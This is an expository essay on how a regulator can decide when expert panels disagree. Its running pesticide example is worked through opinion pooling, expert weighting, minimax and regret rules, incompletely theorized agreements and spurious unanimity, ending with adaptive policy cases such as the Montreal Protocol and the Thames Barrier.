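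Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. The IPCC's vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, illustrates how this can matter. An author whose own estimate wavers between 60 and 70 per cent has to decide whether to write "likely", and she could reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage.

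Even if the three groups of experts could report their beliefs without any such judgment, the regulator would still need the 5 and the 100. A colleague who rated the loss from a needless restriction at 12 would have a threshold of 14.6 per cent, so she would approve the pesticide if she used the pharmacologists' probability of 10 per cent.

### Averaging the experts

The regulator can't use three thresholds or three probabilities at once, so it may try pooling, which combines the experts' probabilities into one with a formula. The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted average. With equal weights, the three groups' probabilities average 17 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss is 17 for approval, 9.25 for restriction and 20 for a ban, so restriction is best.

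The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of harm are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, so the epidemiologists' odds are 1/99, the pharmacologists' 1/9 and the toxicologists' 2/3. Multiplying the three and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.091, or a probability of 8.3 per cent. Restriction is still best, with an expected loss of 7.1 against 8.3 for approval.

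Now suppose the regulator learns that protective clothing is more expensive than it thought, and raises the loss from restricting a harmless pesticide from 5 to 12. With the linear pool, restriction has an expected loss of 15.1 and approval 17, so the regulator restricts the pesticide. With the geometric pool, restriction has an expected loss of 13.5 and approval 8.3, so the regulator approves it. The decisions differ only because of the pooling formula, since the experts' opinions and the losses are the same in both calculations.

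The choice of formula doesn't always affect the decision. Restriction beats approval when its cost in the harmless case is less than 70 times the pooled odds. That limit is 14.3 with the linear pool and 6.4 with the geometric pool, so the formulas lead to different decisions only if the cost is between those two values. A regulator can work out this range before debating the formulas, and may find that the debate is unnecessary because the cost is outside it.

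If the cost does fall in that range, there are reasons for and against each formula. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* surveys them by listing properties a good formula should have. One is that updating on new evidence before pooling should give the same result as updating after. Suppose a new study reports a result that everyone agrees is four times as likely if the pesticide is harmful as if it is not. If each group updates first, their figures become 4, 31 and 73 per cent, which average 36 per cent. Updating the original average of 17 per cent instead gives 45 per cent. The geometric pool gives 27 per cent in either order.

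Elkin and Pettigrew think this may be less of a defect than it looks. Because the toxicologists thought harm was fairly likely, they gave the study's result a higher chance in advance than the epidemiologists did, so they deserve more weight once it arrives. If the result had an 80 per cent chance when the pesticide is harmful and 20 per cent when it isn't, the toxicologists' weight would rise from 33 to 49 per cent. With the new weights, the average of the updated figures is also 45 per cent.

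The geometric pool has a different problem. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds then gives every event a 32.5 per cent chance, and the total falls short of 100. Scaling the figures up fixes this, but then the answer for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which two forecasters both put the chance of a dry day at 50 per cent and disagree only about whether any rain would be light or heavy. If light and heavy rain are counted as separate outcomes, the geometric pool puts the chance of a dry day at 52 per cent. For the pesticide, the pooled chance of no harm could similarly depend on whether the questionnaire listed cancer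 and nerve damage separately.

According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula for combining expert probabilities can both give the same answer whether updating happens before or after combining and add up consistently across categories. Dennis Lindley and others have argued that a pooled opinion isn't any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

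A more practical difference is that one extreme opinion can change the geometric pool far more than the linear pool. If the epidemiologists had said one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the linear pool would hardly change, at 16.7 per cent. The geometric pool would fall to 0.4 per cent, and the regulator would approve the pesticide even with the original losses. Approval would be right if the epidemiologists had excellent evidence, but terrible if they had forgotten that their model might be wrong. Regulators usually have more reason to fear the second case, since scientists sometimes report the result of a calculation without allowing for an error in it.

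### What the probabilities stand for

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. Averaging the probabilities is correct if one of several theories is true and nobody knows which. For example, each group might have correctly worked out the pesticide's risk from one of three theories of how the human body breaks it down, only one of which is true. Each probability should then be weighted by the chance that the theory behind it is true.

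The experts may instead have collected separate evidence about the same question. If they started from the same probability and their evidence is independent, the regulator should multiply the strengths of their evidence. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two experts, but the reasoning extends to three. Suppose everybody first put the chance of harm at 1 per cent. The epidemiologists' evidence left the odds of harm unchanged, the pharmacologists' multiplied them by 11, and the toxicologists' multiplied them by 66. The combined probability of harm is then 88 per cent, at which a ban is best. But if everybody started at 50 per cent, all three groups must have found evidence that the pesticide is safe, and the combined probability is less than one in a thousand. The same three reports can therefore justify a ban, a restriction or an approval.

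The geometric pool lies between these cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that if the experts started from a common probability, the pool gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs. That makes sense if the experts have mostly read the same studies, because adding up their evidence would count each study several times. Tammet and colleagues show that the pool is exactly right for two experts repeating the same evidence.

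Experts on a real panel share some but not all of their evidence, so none of these descriptions will fit exactly. A regulator can still ask the experts what they thought before they saw the main studies, and which studies changed their minds. This seems more useful than asking which formula has the nicest mathematical properties.

Forecasting competitions also offer the regulator limited guidance. Tammet and colleagues cite work in which averaging the logarithms of the odds and then moving the result further from 50 per cent improved forecasts. Multiplying the pesticide's average log odds by 1.5 would lower the pooled chance of harm from 8.3 to 2.7 per cent, and the regulator would approve it. But competitions reward accuracy across many questions, while a regulator may care much more about underestimating a danger than about overestimating it. Tammet and colleagues also warn against judging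 formulas by whether their answers fall on the correct side of 50 per cent. For two reports of 30 and 80 per cent, the linear pool gives 55 per cent and multiplying the odds gives 63. Both are above 50, so this test would score them the same, and it may not show which formula works better near the regulator's threshold of 6.7 per cent.

### Weighting experts by their record

Weighting experts equally gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. As Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the analyst asks each expert to give ranges for several quantities in their field whose true values the experts don't yet know but the analyst will learn. An expert's 90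 per cent ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. If seven of ten true values fall outside them, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least seven only about once in 110,000 attempts.

An expert could always be right by giving enormous ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. It multiplies this score by the expert's score for statistical accuracy and uses the product as the expert's weight in a linear pool, but gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff. If the epidemiologists earned 70 per cent of the weight, the pharmacologists 25 and the toxicologists 5, the pooled chance of harm would be 5.2 per cent. That is below the original threshold, so the regulator would approve the pesticide.

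Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. The best and worst experts on a panel typically differed greatly in accuracy. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the studies when the same questions set the weights and tested the result, though this test favors performance weighting. When some questions set the weights and others tested them, performance weighting still had the better combined score in 26 studies. Its ranges were much more informative than those from equal weighting, but less statistically accurate. So a regulator who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

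Cooke was testing his own method, and earlier reviews by other researchers had found mixed results. One found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke object that those reviews removed one question at a time, which they think puts performance weighting at a disadvantage. Good test questions that resemble the disputed one are also hard to find, probably because the experts would have stopped disagreeing if there were many of them. A toxicologist who predicts next year's rat studies very well may know little about what small doses do to people over thirty years, which is what the regulator needs to know.

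### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

The United States has long combined rival expert models into one number to protect nuclear power plants from earthquakes. In the 1980s two large studies, one by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and one by the electricity industry's research institute, gave very different estimates of the hazard at the same plants in the central and eastern United States. Much of the gap came from a single ground-motion expert whose model dominated Livermore's average. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) worked on the problem, and in 1997 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the committee's advice on using expert judgment. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives the current guidance.

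In the more elaborate SSHAC studies, scientists who favour a particular model defend it at workshops. A separate team of evaluators questions them and has to consider every credible model, including any its members dislike. The evaluators then build a logic tree, which branches wherever the models differ, for instance over how large an earthquake a fault can produce. They weight each branch, and a review panel checks that they haven't ignored anything. The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range of the technically defensible interpretations", a requirement quoted by Sandia National Laboratories, rather than the experts' average opinion. This means the hazard should reflect the best estimate, the main spread around it and the extremes.

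Each path through the tree gives a curve showing the yearly chance of exceeding each strength of shaking. Suppose there were only three paths, with yearly chances of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.7 in 10,000 that shaking exceeds 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity). With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 1 in 10,000. The NRC's 2007 guidance on design starts from the shaking that has this average chance, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on how much stronger the 1-in-100,000 shaking is. If the 1-in-100,000 shaking were 0.75 g, the factor would be 0.6 × 2.5^0.8, or about 1.25, and engineers would design the plant for roughly 0.37 g.

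The single design value comes from a linear pool, with weights that the evaluators must justify in writing. Anyone who disagrees can look up the branch and see how much it affects the result. But the most alarming model still has a disproportionate effect on the average. In this example it has a fifth of the weight and contributes 54 per cent of the total. For this reason, Julian Bommer, who helped write the 2018 guidelines, and Norman Abrahamson argued in 2005 that regulators should choose a percentile of the curves instead of relying on the average.

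The pesticide regulator could copy the workshops and the published weights, but choosing an action would be harder. A small change in a weight shifts a ground-motion value slightly, but it can switch a pesticide decision from one option to another. The seismic guidance also sets the target chance of shaking before any debate about a particular site. Few pesticide regulators have a similar target, so most must debate the acceptable risk and the evidence at the same time.

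### Deciding without a single probability

The regulator might not trust any pooled probability and instead use a decision rule that doesn't need one. The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst-case loss is 100 for approval, 30 for restriction and 20 for a ban, so the regulator would ban the pesticide. This rule doesn't use the experts' probabilities, so the regulator would still choose the ban if all three groups agreed that the chance of harm was one in a million.

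Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in each case. If the pesticide is harmful, the ban is best, and the regret is 80 for approval and 10 for restriction. If it is harmless, approval is best, and the regret is 5 for restriction and 20 for the ban. The largest regret is 80 for approval, 10 for restriction and 20 for the ban, so the rule selects restriction.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret when data narrow an unknown quantity to a range without showing where in the range it lies. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows how far minimax regret can differ from worst-case reasoning. A planner knows how well off people are now and how many would prefer a new policy, but not how much they would gain or lose. A planner who considers only the worst case always keeps the present policy, because those who prefer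 the new one might gain almost nothing while everyone else loses everything. Under minimax regret, if average welfare is now 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner adopts the new policy once more than 60 per cent of people prefer it.

Manski also points out that minimax regret can favour splitting a population between policies. If the pesticide regulator could ban the product in a fifth of the country and restrict it in the rest, the largest regret would fall from 10 to 8. A regulator that must give a single verdict can't divide the country this way, so its largest regret stays at 10.

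In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less drastic kind of caution. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected loss under every probability in a set, then chooses the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. This fits many people's preference for betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one whose mixture they don't know. If the set consists of the three groups' figures, the worst expected losses are 40 for approval, 15 for restriction and 20 for the ban, so the regulator restricts the pesticide.

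The worst figures for approval and restriction come from the toxicologists, and the ban's is a constant 20. In a problem like this one, the rule amounts to believing whoever is most worried, and the epidemiologists could change their estimate from 1 per cent to one in a billion without changing the result. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines a version that uses expected regret instead. This gives the epidemiologists some influence, because they think a ban would probably be a waste. The ban's largest expected regret, 19.8, comes from their estimate, while approval's 32 and restriction's 7 come from the toxicologists'. The regulator would again restrict the pesticide.

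Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, begin with a proposed policy instead of a set of probabilities. In their method, robust decision making, analysts run the policy through thousands of computer scenarios, find the conditions in which it does badly, and then look for changes that would help. They wait until the end to ask people whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. Water planners used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River to find which combinations of low flow and drought would leave too little water in the reservoirs under the existing rules.

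Using robust decision making, the regulator would first work out when restricting the pesticide is a bad choice. Restriction is worse than approval if the chance of harm is below 6.7 per cent, and worse than a ban if it is above 60 per cent. The regulator might also look for an option that every group thinks is fairly close to the best. The epidemiologists think restriction costs 4.25 more than the best option, and the other two groups think it is the best option. The toxicologists think approval costs 25 more than the best option, and the epidemiologists think a ban costs 19 more. This is a good argument for restriction, and it can persuade people who will never agree on a probability. The method gives less guidance if every option does badly in some scenario that someone takes seriously. The analysts must also choose which scenarios to run and how bad a result counts as failure.

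### Which experts and options count

When a rule depends on the worst expected loss, the decision can depend heavily on whose estimates are included. Suppose a fourth group says the chance of harm is 70 per cent. The worst expected loss from restriction rises from 15 to 22.5, and the regulator now bans the pesticide. The result would be the same even if the fourth group had one member and the others had hundreds. An average gives a small group little influence if its weight is small, but this rule counts every included estimate in full, however few people support it.

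Elkin and Pettigrew run into this difficulty with the approach they favour. They show that the regulator satisfies every property on their list if it keeps the whole set of opinions instead of pooling them into one. But they admit that an expert who knows this can submit an extreme figure to stretch the set in one direction, and that a group whose opinions range from 1 to 99 per cent has almost no opinion left. It isn't obvious how to give such an expert less weight without ignoring them altogether. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) proposes attaching a weight to each probability, so that regret under a fringe estimate counts for less, but this brings back the problem of choosing weights.

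Expected regret is more resistant in this example. With the 70 per cent group included, the largest expected regret is 8.5 for restriction and still 19.8 for the ban, since the epidemiologists' probability hasn't changed. But regret has a different weakness, because it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes to ban the pesticide and also pay for a substitute. If the pesticide is harmful, other countries buy the substitute and the loss is only 5, but if it is harmless, nobody does and the loss is 60. Compared with this new option, restriction has a regret of 25 in the harmful case. The ban's largest regret is still 20, so the regulator switches from restriction to the ban because of a proposal it rejects.

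*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) discusses this problem and another, that minimax regret can select an option that no set of probabilities would support. This can happen with the pesticide. If restricting a harmless pesticide costs 18, restriction is better than approval only when the chance of harm is above 20.5 per cent, and better than a ban only when the chance is below 16.7 per cent. Restriction is therefore not the best option at any probability, but minimax regret selects it because its largest regret is 18, against 20 for the ban and 80 for approval.

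Pooling also produces results that may look odd. None of the three groups believes the average of 17 per cent, and an average can favour an action that no expert wanted. If there were only two groups, one saying 1 per cent and the other 70, the first would approve the pesticide and the second would ban it, but their average of 35.5 per cent would favour restricting it. That seems acceptable, since each group considers restriction second best and much better than the other group's choice. An average that no group believes may even help the official who has to decide, because if she is unsure which group is right, 17 per cent is her own estimate.

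Averaging can still create beliefs that every expert rejects. Suppose two groups agree that harm to people and harm to bees are unrelated. The optimists put the chance of each harm at 10 per cent, and so the chance of both at 1 per cent. The pessimists put the chance of each at 50 per cent, and so the chance of both at 25 per cent. The averages are 30 per cent for each harm and 13 per cent for both, but the chance of both would be 9 per cent if the harms were unrelated. An official who uses the averages will therefore treat dead bees as evidence of harm to people. This may be sensible, because dead bees suggest that the pessimists are right. But Elkin and Pettigrew think such changes have practical consequences that a group should care about.

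### Choosing the rule and the losses

The table below shows what the regulator would do under each rule if the loss from restricting a harmless pesticide were 5, 12 or 18. The other losses and the three groups' probabilities stay the same.

| Rule | Cost of 5 | Cost of 12 | Cost of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | Restrict | Restrict | Approve |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | Restrict | Approve | Approve |
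| Least bad worst outcome | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Least bad worst expected loss | Restrict | Restrict | Ban |

If the cost is 5, four of the five rules agree, and a regulator who restricts the pesticide needs to answer only people who think that probabilities should play no part. If the cost is 18, the choice of rule can lead to any of the three decisions. Further calculation can't settle which rule to use, so someone has to decide how cautious to be on other people's behalf. People who spray the pesticide for a living may reasonably want more caution than people who only eat cheap bread.

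Setting the losses involves the same sort of judgment. To put illness and harvests on one scale, somebody has to say how many lost harvests are as bad as one case of cancer, and adding the losses together hides who bears them. The manufacturer will assign a needless restriction a loss of 12 or more, while a farm workers' union may say 5. Since 12 lies in the range where the two pooling formulas disagree, an official who accepts the manufacturer's figure can choose the formula that gives the answer she wants and describe the choice as technical. This would be harder if the regulator published its losses and its rule before it saw the experts' probabilities.

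Rudner thought that scientists make value judgments whether or not they notice, and that leaving these judgments unexamined puts part of the scientific method out of control. He hoped a science of ethics would eventually show which judgments are right, though he expected this to take many generations. Until then, an official who uses the loss figures in a consultant's spreadsheet has still chosen them, and people affected by the decision can fairly ask her why.

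## Measures that rival views can share or later revise

In the pesticide example, the pharmacologists and the toxicologists both favoured restriction, although the pharmacologists put the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the toxicologists put it at 40. An official advised by only those two groups would not need to know which was right. People who disagree about the facts, or about what matters, can sometimes support the same measure. When they can't, an official may still be able to choose one that she can change once the evidence improves.

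### Agreement without shared principles

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people in legal disputes tend to agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges with incompatible theories of punishment might still agree that a parking fine should not exceed the price of the car. Sunstein thinks these incompletely theorized agreements keep societies stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect.

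Sunstein's Tanner Lectures of 1994, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who had already observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) compares Sunstein's idea with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which Catholics and secular humanists, for example, endorse the same basic principles of justice for different reasons. The agreements Sunstein describes usually concern something smaller, such as one case or one practice. But in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) he also includes agreement on abstract phrases like "equality under the law", which people can write into a constitution while disagreeing about what they require.

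The EU's glyphosate rules show how people who disagree about the science might support the same measure. The Commission capped farm use of glyphosate to protect small plant-eating mammals. People who don't think glyphosate causes lymphoma can support the cap for that reason, and people who do can also support it because farm workers will handle less glyphosate. Both groups correctly expect farmers to spray less, and they don't have to agree about lymphoma to support the cap.

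Such an agreement is vulnerable to change. If new research showed that the mammals could tolerate twice the dose, one group would want to raise the cap and the other would refuse. The philosopher Amy Berg nevertheless thinks, in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019), that people who disagree about the ideal society can use incompletely theorized agreements to make progress over time. That seems plausible as long as they expect to renegotiate.

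### Spurious unanimity

The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thought some agreements of this sort should carry no weight. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), he attacks the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect a flood of goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest expect only a little extra trade, which will make life easier and leave their traditions alone. Mongin argues that an international organisation that has offered to pay for the bridge should not treat the country's unanimity as a reason to build it.

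A regulation can attract the same kind of support. Suppose a government proposes that every gene-edited crop must pass a field trial before farmers can plant it. An environmental group wants to delay planting for as long as possible and is 90 per cent sure that the trials will do so. The seed companies want to sell the crops soon and are 90 per cent sure that the trials will bring them to market faster by reassuring shoppers. Let delay be worth +1 to the environmental group and −1 to the companies, and let a faster launch be worth the reverse. Having no rule is worth 0 to both. Each side then expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8, from the rule.

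These figures add up to a total expected gain of 1.6, but only because the two sides disagree about what the trials will do, and at most one of them is right. If both thought delay had a 70 per cent chance, the environmental group would expect to gain 0.4 and the companies to lose 0.4. For any shared chance of delay q, the environmental group's expected gain would be 2q − 1 and the companies' 1 − 2q, which add up to zero. The rule works like a bet between the two sides, and although people may choose to bet with each other, a government has no reason to arrange it for them.

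A minister can check for this by recalculating each side's gain with the other side's forecast. The environmental group and the companies would then each lose 0.8, so they agree only because one side is mistaken. The pharmacologists and toxicologists who favour restricting the pesticide pass the check, because each group would still choose restriction if it adopted the other's probability.

Sunstein's account partly survives Mongin's objection, because Sunstein expects people to share at least a low-level explanation of the result. The supporters of the glyphosate cap share one, since they all think it will reduce spraying, but the supporters of the crop trials don't agree even on what the trials would do. Mongin asks for more agreement than Sunstein does, and considers a version of the principle under which unanimity counts only if people agree about both the probabilities and the ranking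 of the outcomes. He concludes only that when people's reasons conflict, their unanimity doesn't show whether the measure is good or bad. He also distinguishes the principle he is criticizing from democratic sovereignty, the idea that the people may make what laws they like. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that idea, but not a fatal one. A parliament could therefore pass the crop trials legitimately, but the unanimous vote wouldn't be evidence that the trials are a good policy.

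Even his stricter version can fail, because people can agree about a probability while holding different pieces of the evidence. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, but it could also happen in laboratories. Suppose a product is dangerous only if it contains both of two impurities, and each impurity turns up in one batch in ten, independently of the other. One laboratory tests a batch for the first impurity and finds it. Since the second is rare, it reports a 10 per cent chance of danger. Another laboratory finds the second impurity and reports 10 per cent for the same reason. Averaging their figures gives 10 per cent, yet the batch is certainly dangerous. If the laboratories had shared their test results, both would have known the batch was dangerous. This is a strong argument against letting a panel agree on a number without reporting how each member reached it.

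### When the reasons and the verdict get different majorities

A panel that does discuss its reasons can face another difficulty. Suppose a law lets a regulator restrict a chemical only if it can cause harm and people are exposed to enough of it. Three experts consider whether each condition is met, and then the verdict.

| | Can it cause harm? | Are people exposed to enough? | Restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
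| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the panel is not, because it accepts both conditions for a restriction by two votes to one and then rejects the restriction by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* points out that it matters for real expert panels because it can happen without anyone reasoning badly.

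Changing the voting system doesn't remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2001), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, proves that a procedure cannot always produce a consistent result if it also accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same method using only the votes on that question. A panel has to give up one of these requirements, and most would give up deciding every question by the same method. They can vote on the conditions and let the verdict follow, which restricts the chemical above, or vote on the verdict alone, which doesn't.

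Neither voting on the conditions nor voting on the verdict is better for every purpose. Suppose each of the three experts has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and all the answers are independent. If both conditions hold, so the chemical should be restricted, voting on the conditions leads to a restriction 61 per cent of the time and voting on the verdict 49 per cent. If only one condition holds, voting on the conditions wrongly restricts the chemical 17 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for voting on the verdict. Someone who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will want the panel to vote on the conditions, so the choice of voting procedure depends on the same value judgment as the losses in a decision table.

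The opposite can also happen, and it is closer to Sunstein's agreements. Suppose the law allows a restriction if the chemical harms farm workers, bees or drinking water. One expert is convinced only about the workers, another only about the bees, and a third only about the water. All three vote to restrict, although a majority rejects each ground. Mongin (2008) saw a connection between this case and his earlier paper. He relaxed one of the usual conditions in the theory of such votes, found that the only consistent procedures still let one member dictate the result, and concluded that the problem was the requirement that a group accept whatever all its members accept.

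That suspicion seems excessive in this case. If each ground has one chance in three of being true and they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 70 per cent, which may justify a restriction. The three experts' reasons can all be right at once, unlike those of the environmental group and the seed companies. But the panel could not honestly publish any single finding that explains its decision, and a majority would reject each ground if someone challenged them one at a time.

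### What it would be worth to know

Experts who share aims and disagree only about facts can also try to find out who is right. Thomas Mulligan argues in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* that most political disputes are of this kind. For instance, he thinks both sides of the American argument about climate change agree that people should fight it if it is happening. This is probably too optimistic, and he grants that people who accept the science still disagree about what they owe to future generations. But the three groups in the pesticide example do fit his description, because they all use the same table of losses.

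Decision theorists value an answer by how much it would reduce the expected loss. The regulator would ban the pesticide and lose 20 if it knew the pesticide was harmful, and would approve it and lose nothing if it knew it was harmless. Its expected loss with perfect information is therefore 20 times the chance of harm. Subtracting this from the expected loss of the best choice it could make now gives the value of the information.

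| Whose probability | Chance of harm | Expected loss of best choice now | Expected loss with perfect information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologists | 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pharmacologists | 10% | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Toxicologists | 40% | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Equal-weight average | 17% | 9.25 | 3.4 | 5.85 |

A regulator using the average probability should be willing to spend up to 5.85 to learn the truth. But the toxicologists would pay nearly nine times as much as the epidemiologists, who are already fairly sure of the answer. Suppose each year of research costs 0.8 and has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question if earlier years have not, and the regulator must fix the length of the programme in advance. The epidemiologists would not start, because the first year is worth only 0.4 to them. The pharmacologists would pay for two years and the toxicologists for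 three. Their disagreement about the pesticide therefore leads the groups to disagree about how long to study it.

Real studies are less informative, and people value them only if the result could change what they would do. The epidemiologists would prefer restriction to approval only after a result at least seven times as likely with a harmful pesticide as with a harmless one. A study that raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the pesticide is harmful and 20 per cent if it is harmless is worth nothing to them, because they would approve the pesticide whatever it found. It is worth 1.4 to the toxicologists, who would move from restriction to a ban if it raised the alarm, and 2.2 to the pharmacologists, the group in the middle, who would approve the pesticide if it didn't.

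The pesticide will have some legal status while the research goes on. If the losses in the table build up evenly over ten years, the toxicologists expect each year of approval to cause 2.5 more in losses than a year of restriction, while the epidemiologists expect each year of restriction to cause about 0.4 more than a year of approval. This difference is a reasonable argument for restricting the pesticide during the study, though a manufacturer would have to trust that the restriction will end if the result is reassuring.

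If the study were quick, inexpensive and conclusive, all three groups could agree in advance to restrict the pesticide for now, then ban or approve it according to the result. Compared with restricting it permanently, the epidemiologists expect to gain about 5, the pharmacologists 5.5 and the toxicologists 7. The epidemiologists expect approval, while the toxicologists think a ban has a good chance. Each group would still gain under another group's forecast, because everyone wants the pesticide banned if it is harmful and approved if it isn't. The environmental group and the seed companies also have different hopes for the crop trials, but no such plan would satisfy them both, because they want opposite things whatever the trials show.

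However, writing a plan of this kind requires stating some reasons. Regulators need a trigger, an observation fixed in advance that obliges an authority to reconsider or change a measure. People who never said why they supported a measure can't say what should reopen it. Supporters of the glyphosate cap would need one trigger for mammals and another for lymphoma. Sunstein's method avoids an argument about reasons at the start, but people must have part of that argument when they write the review clause.

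### The ozone treaty's calendar

The Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, sets dates for reviewing its controls. Scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica only two years earlier and still disagreed about its cause. Some blamed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, while others suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle. The governments that signed the treaty agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment.

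The treaty makes it fairly easy to act on a reassessment. Governments can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without having every national parliament ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Within weeks of the signing of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, evidence from aircraft flying through the ozone hole pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs. At the first reassessment, in London in 1990, governments agreed to end the use of CFCs in 2000 instead of halving it. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. The original cuts were too weak, since they would have let chlorine in the upper atmosphere keep rising and CFCs turned out to be the cause of the damage. But they were as much as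 governments could agree on at the time, and were replaced in less than three years.

The fixed calendar helped because nobody had to persuade others that the evidence was alarming enough to call a meeting. It's harder to say how much it helped, because chemical companies found substitutes faster than many people expected. A review of a treaty on coal would have met far more resistance. The calendar also kept scientists measuring, and their monitoring eventually caught a breach. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

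### The Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close across the river to keep North Sea surges out of London, began operating in 1982. The Environment Agency runs it and has to plan for a sea level that scientists cannot predict precisely. A new barrier built for a 2-metre rise that never comes would waste a great deal of money, but London would flood if the agency planned for half a metre and the sea rose by two. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, the agency does the work that most forecasts call for, such as maintaining and raising the river walls, and postpones choosing a replacement for the barrier. Staff check every five years whether the estuary is changing as projected and review the full plan every ten years (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021).

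The checks have changed the plan. The first five-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected, and judged a much faster rise unlikely. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021) then reported that the rise had accelerated over the past few decades and that climate change was wearing out the defences more quickly. In 2023, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency brought forward the deadline for adapting the walls upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the deadline for choosing a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, kept all the options open, and planned to have the chosen one in place by 2070.

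On 6 August 2026 the agency added a summary of the latest check, the 15-year monitoring review, to its page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

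Those dates don't fit the plan. If the government decides in 2040 and the work takes 30 years, the new barrier will be ready in 2070. To have one by 2060, the government would have to decide by 2030, and to have one by 2050, it should have decided in 2020. The 2040 deadline is early enough only if the present barrier lasts until 2060 and builders can replace it in 20 years. London took 29 years to get working gates after the 1953 flood that prompted the present barrier.

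Setting a trigger requires a forecast of how much time will be left after it goes off. Suppose engineers need 30 years' notice before the sea reaches a height that a barrier cannot handle. If the sea rises 4.5 millimetres a year, they can start work when it is 13.5 centimetres below that height. If the rate then doubles, the same trigger gives them only 15 years. An adaptive plan needs less agreement about the distant future than a fixed one, but it still requires an estimate of how fast conditions might change in the meantime, and experts may disagree about that too.

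People with rival views may also disagree about what to count. Carbon Brief reports that the Thames Barrier reaches its limit of effectiveness at an average of 50 closures a year, because staff need time for maintenance. It closed 74 times in the 2010s, 50 of them in the winter of 2013–14. Someone who looked only at that winter could say that the barrier had reached its limit, but the average for the decade was about seven closures a year. The Greenwich Wire reports that 50 a year are expected by 2035.

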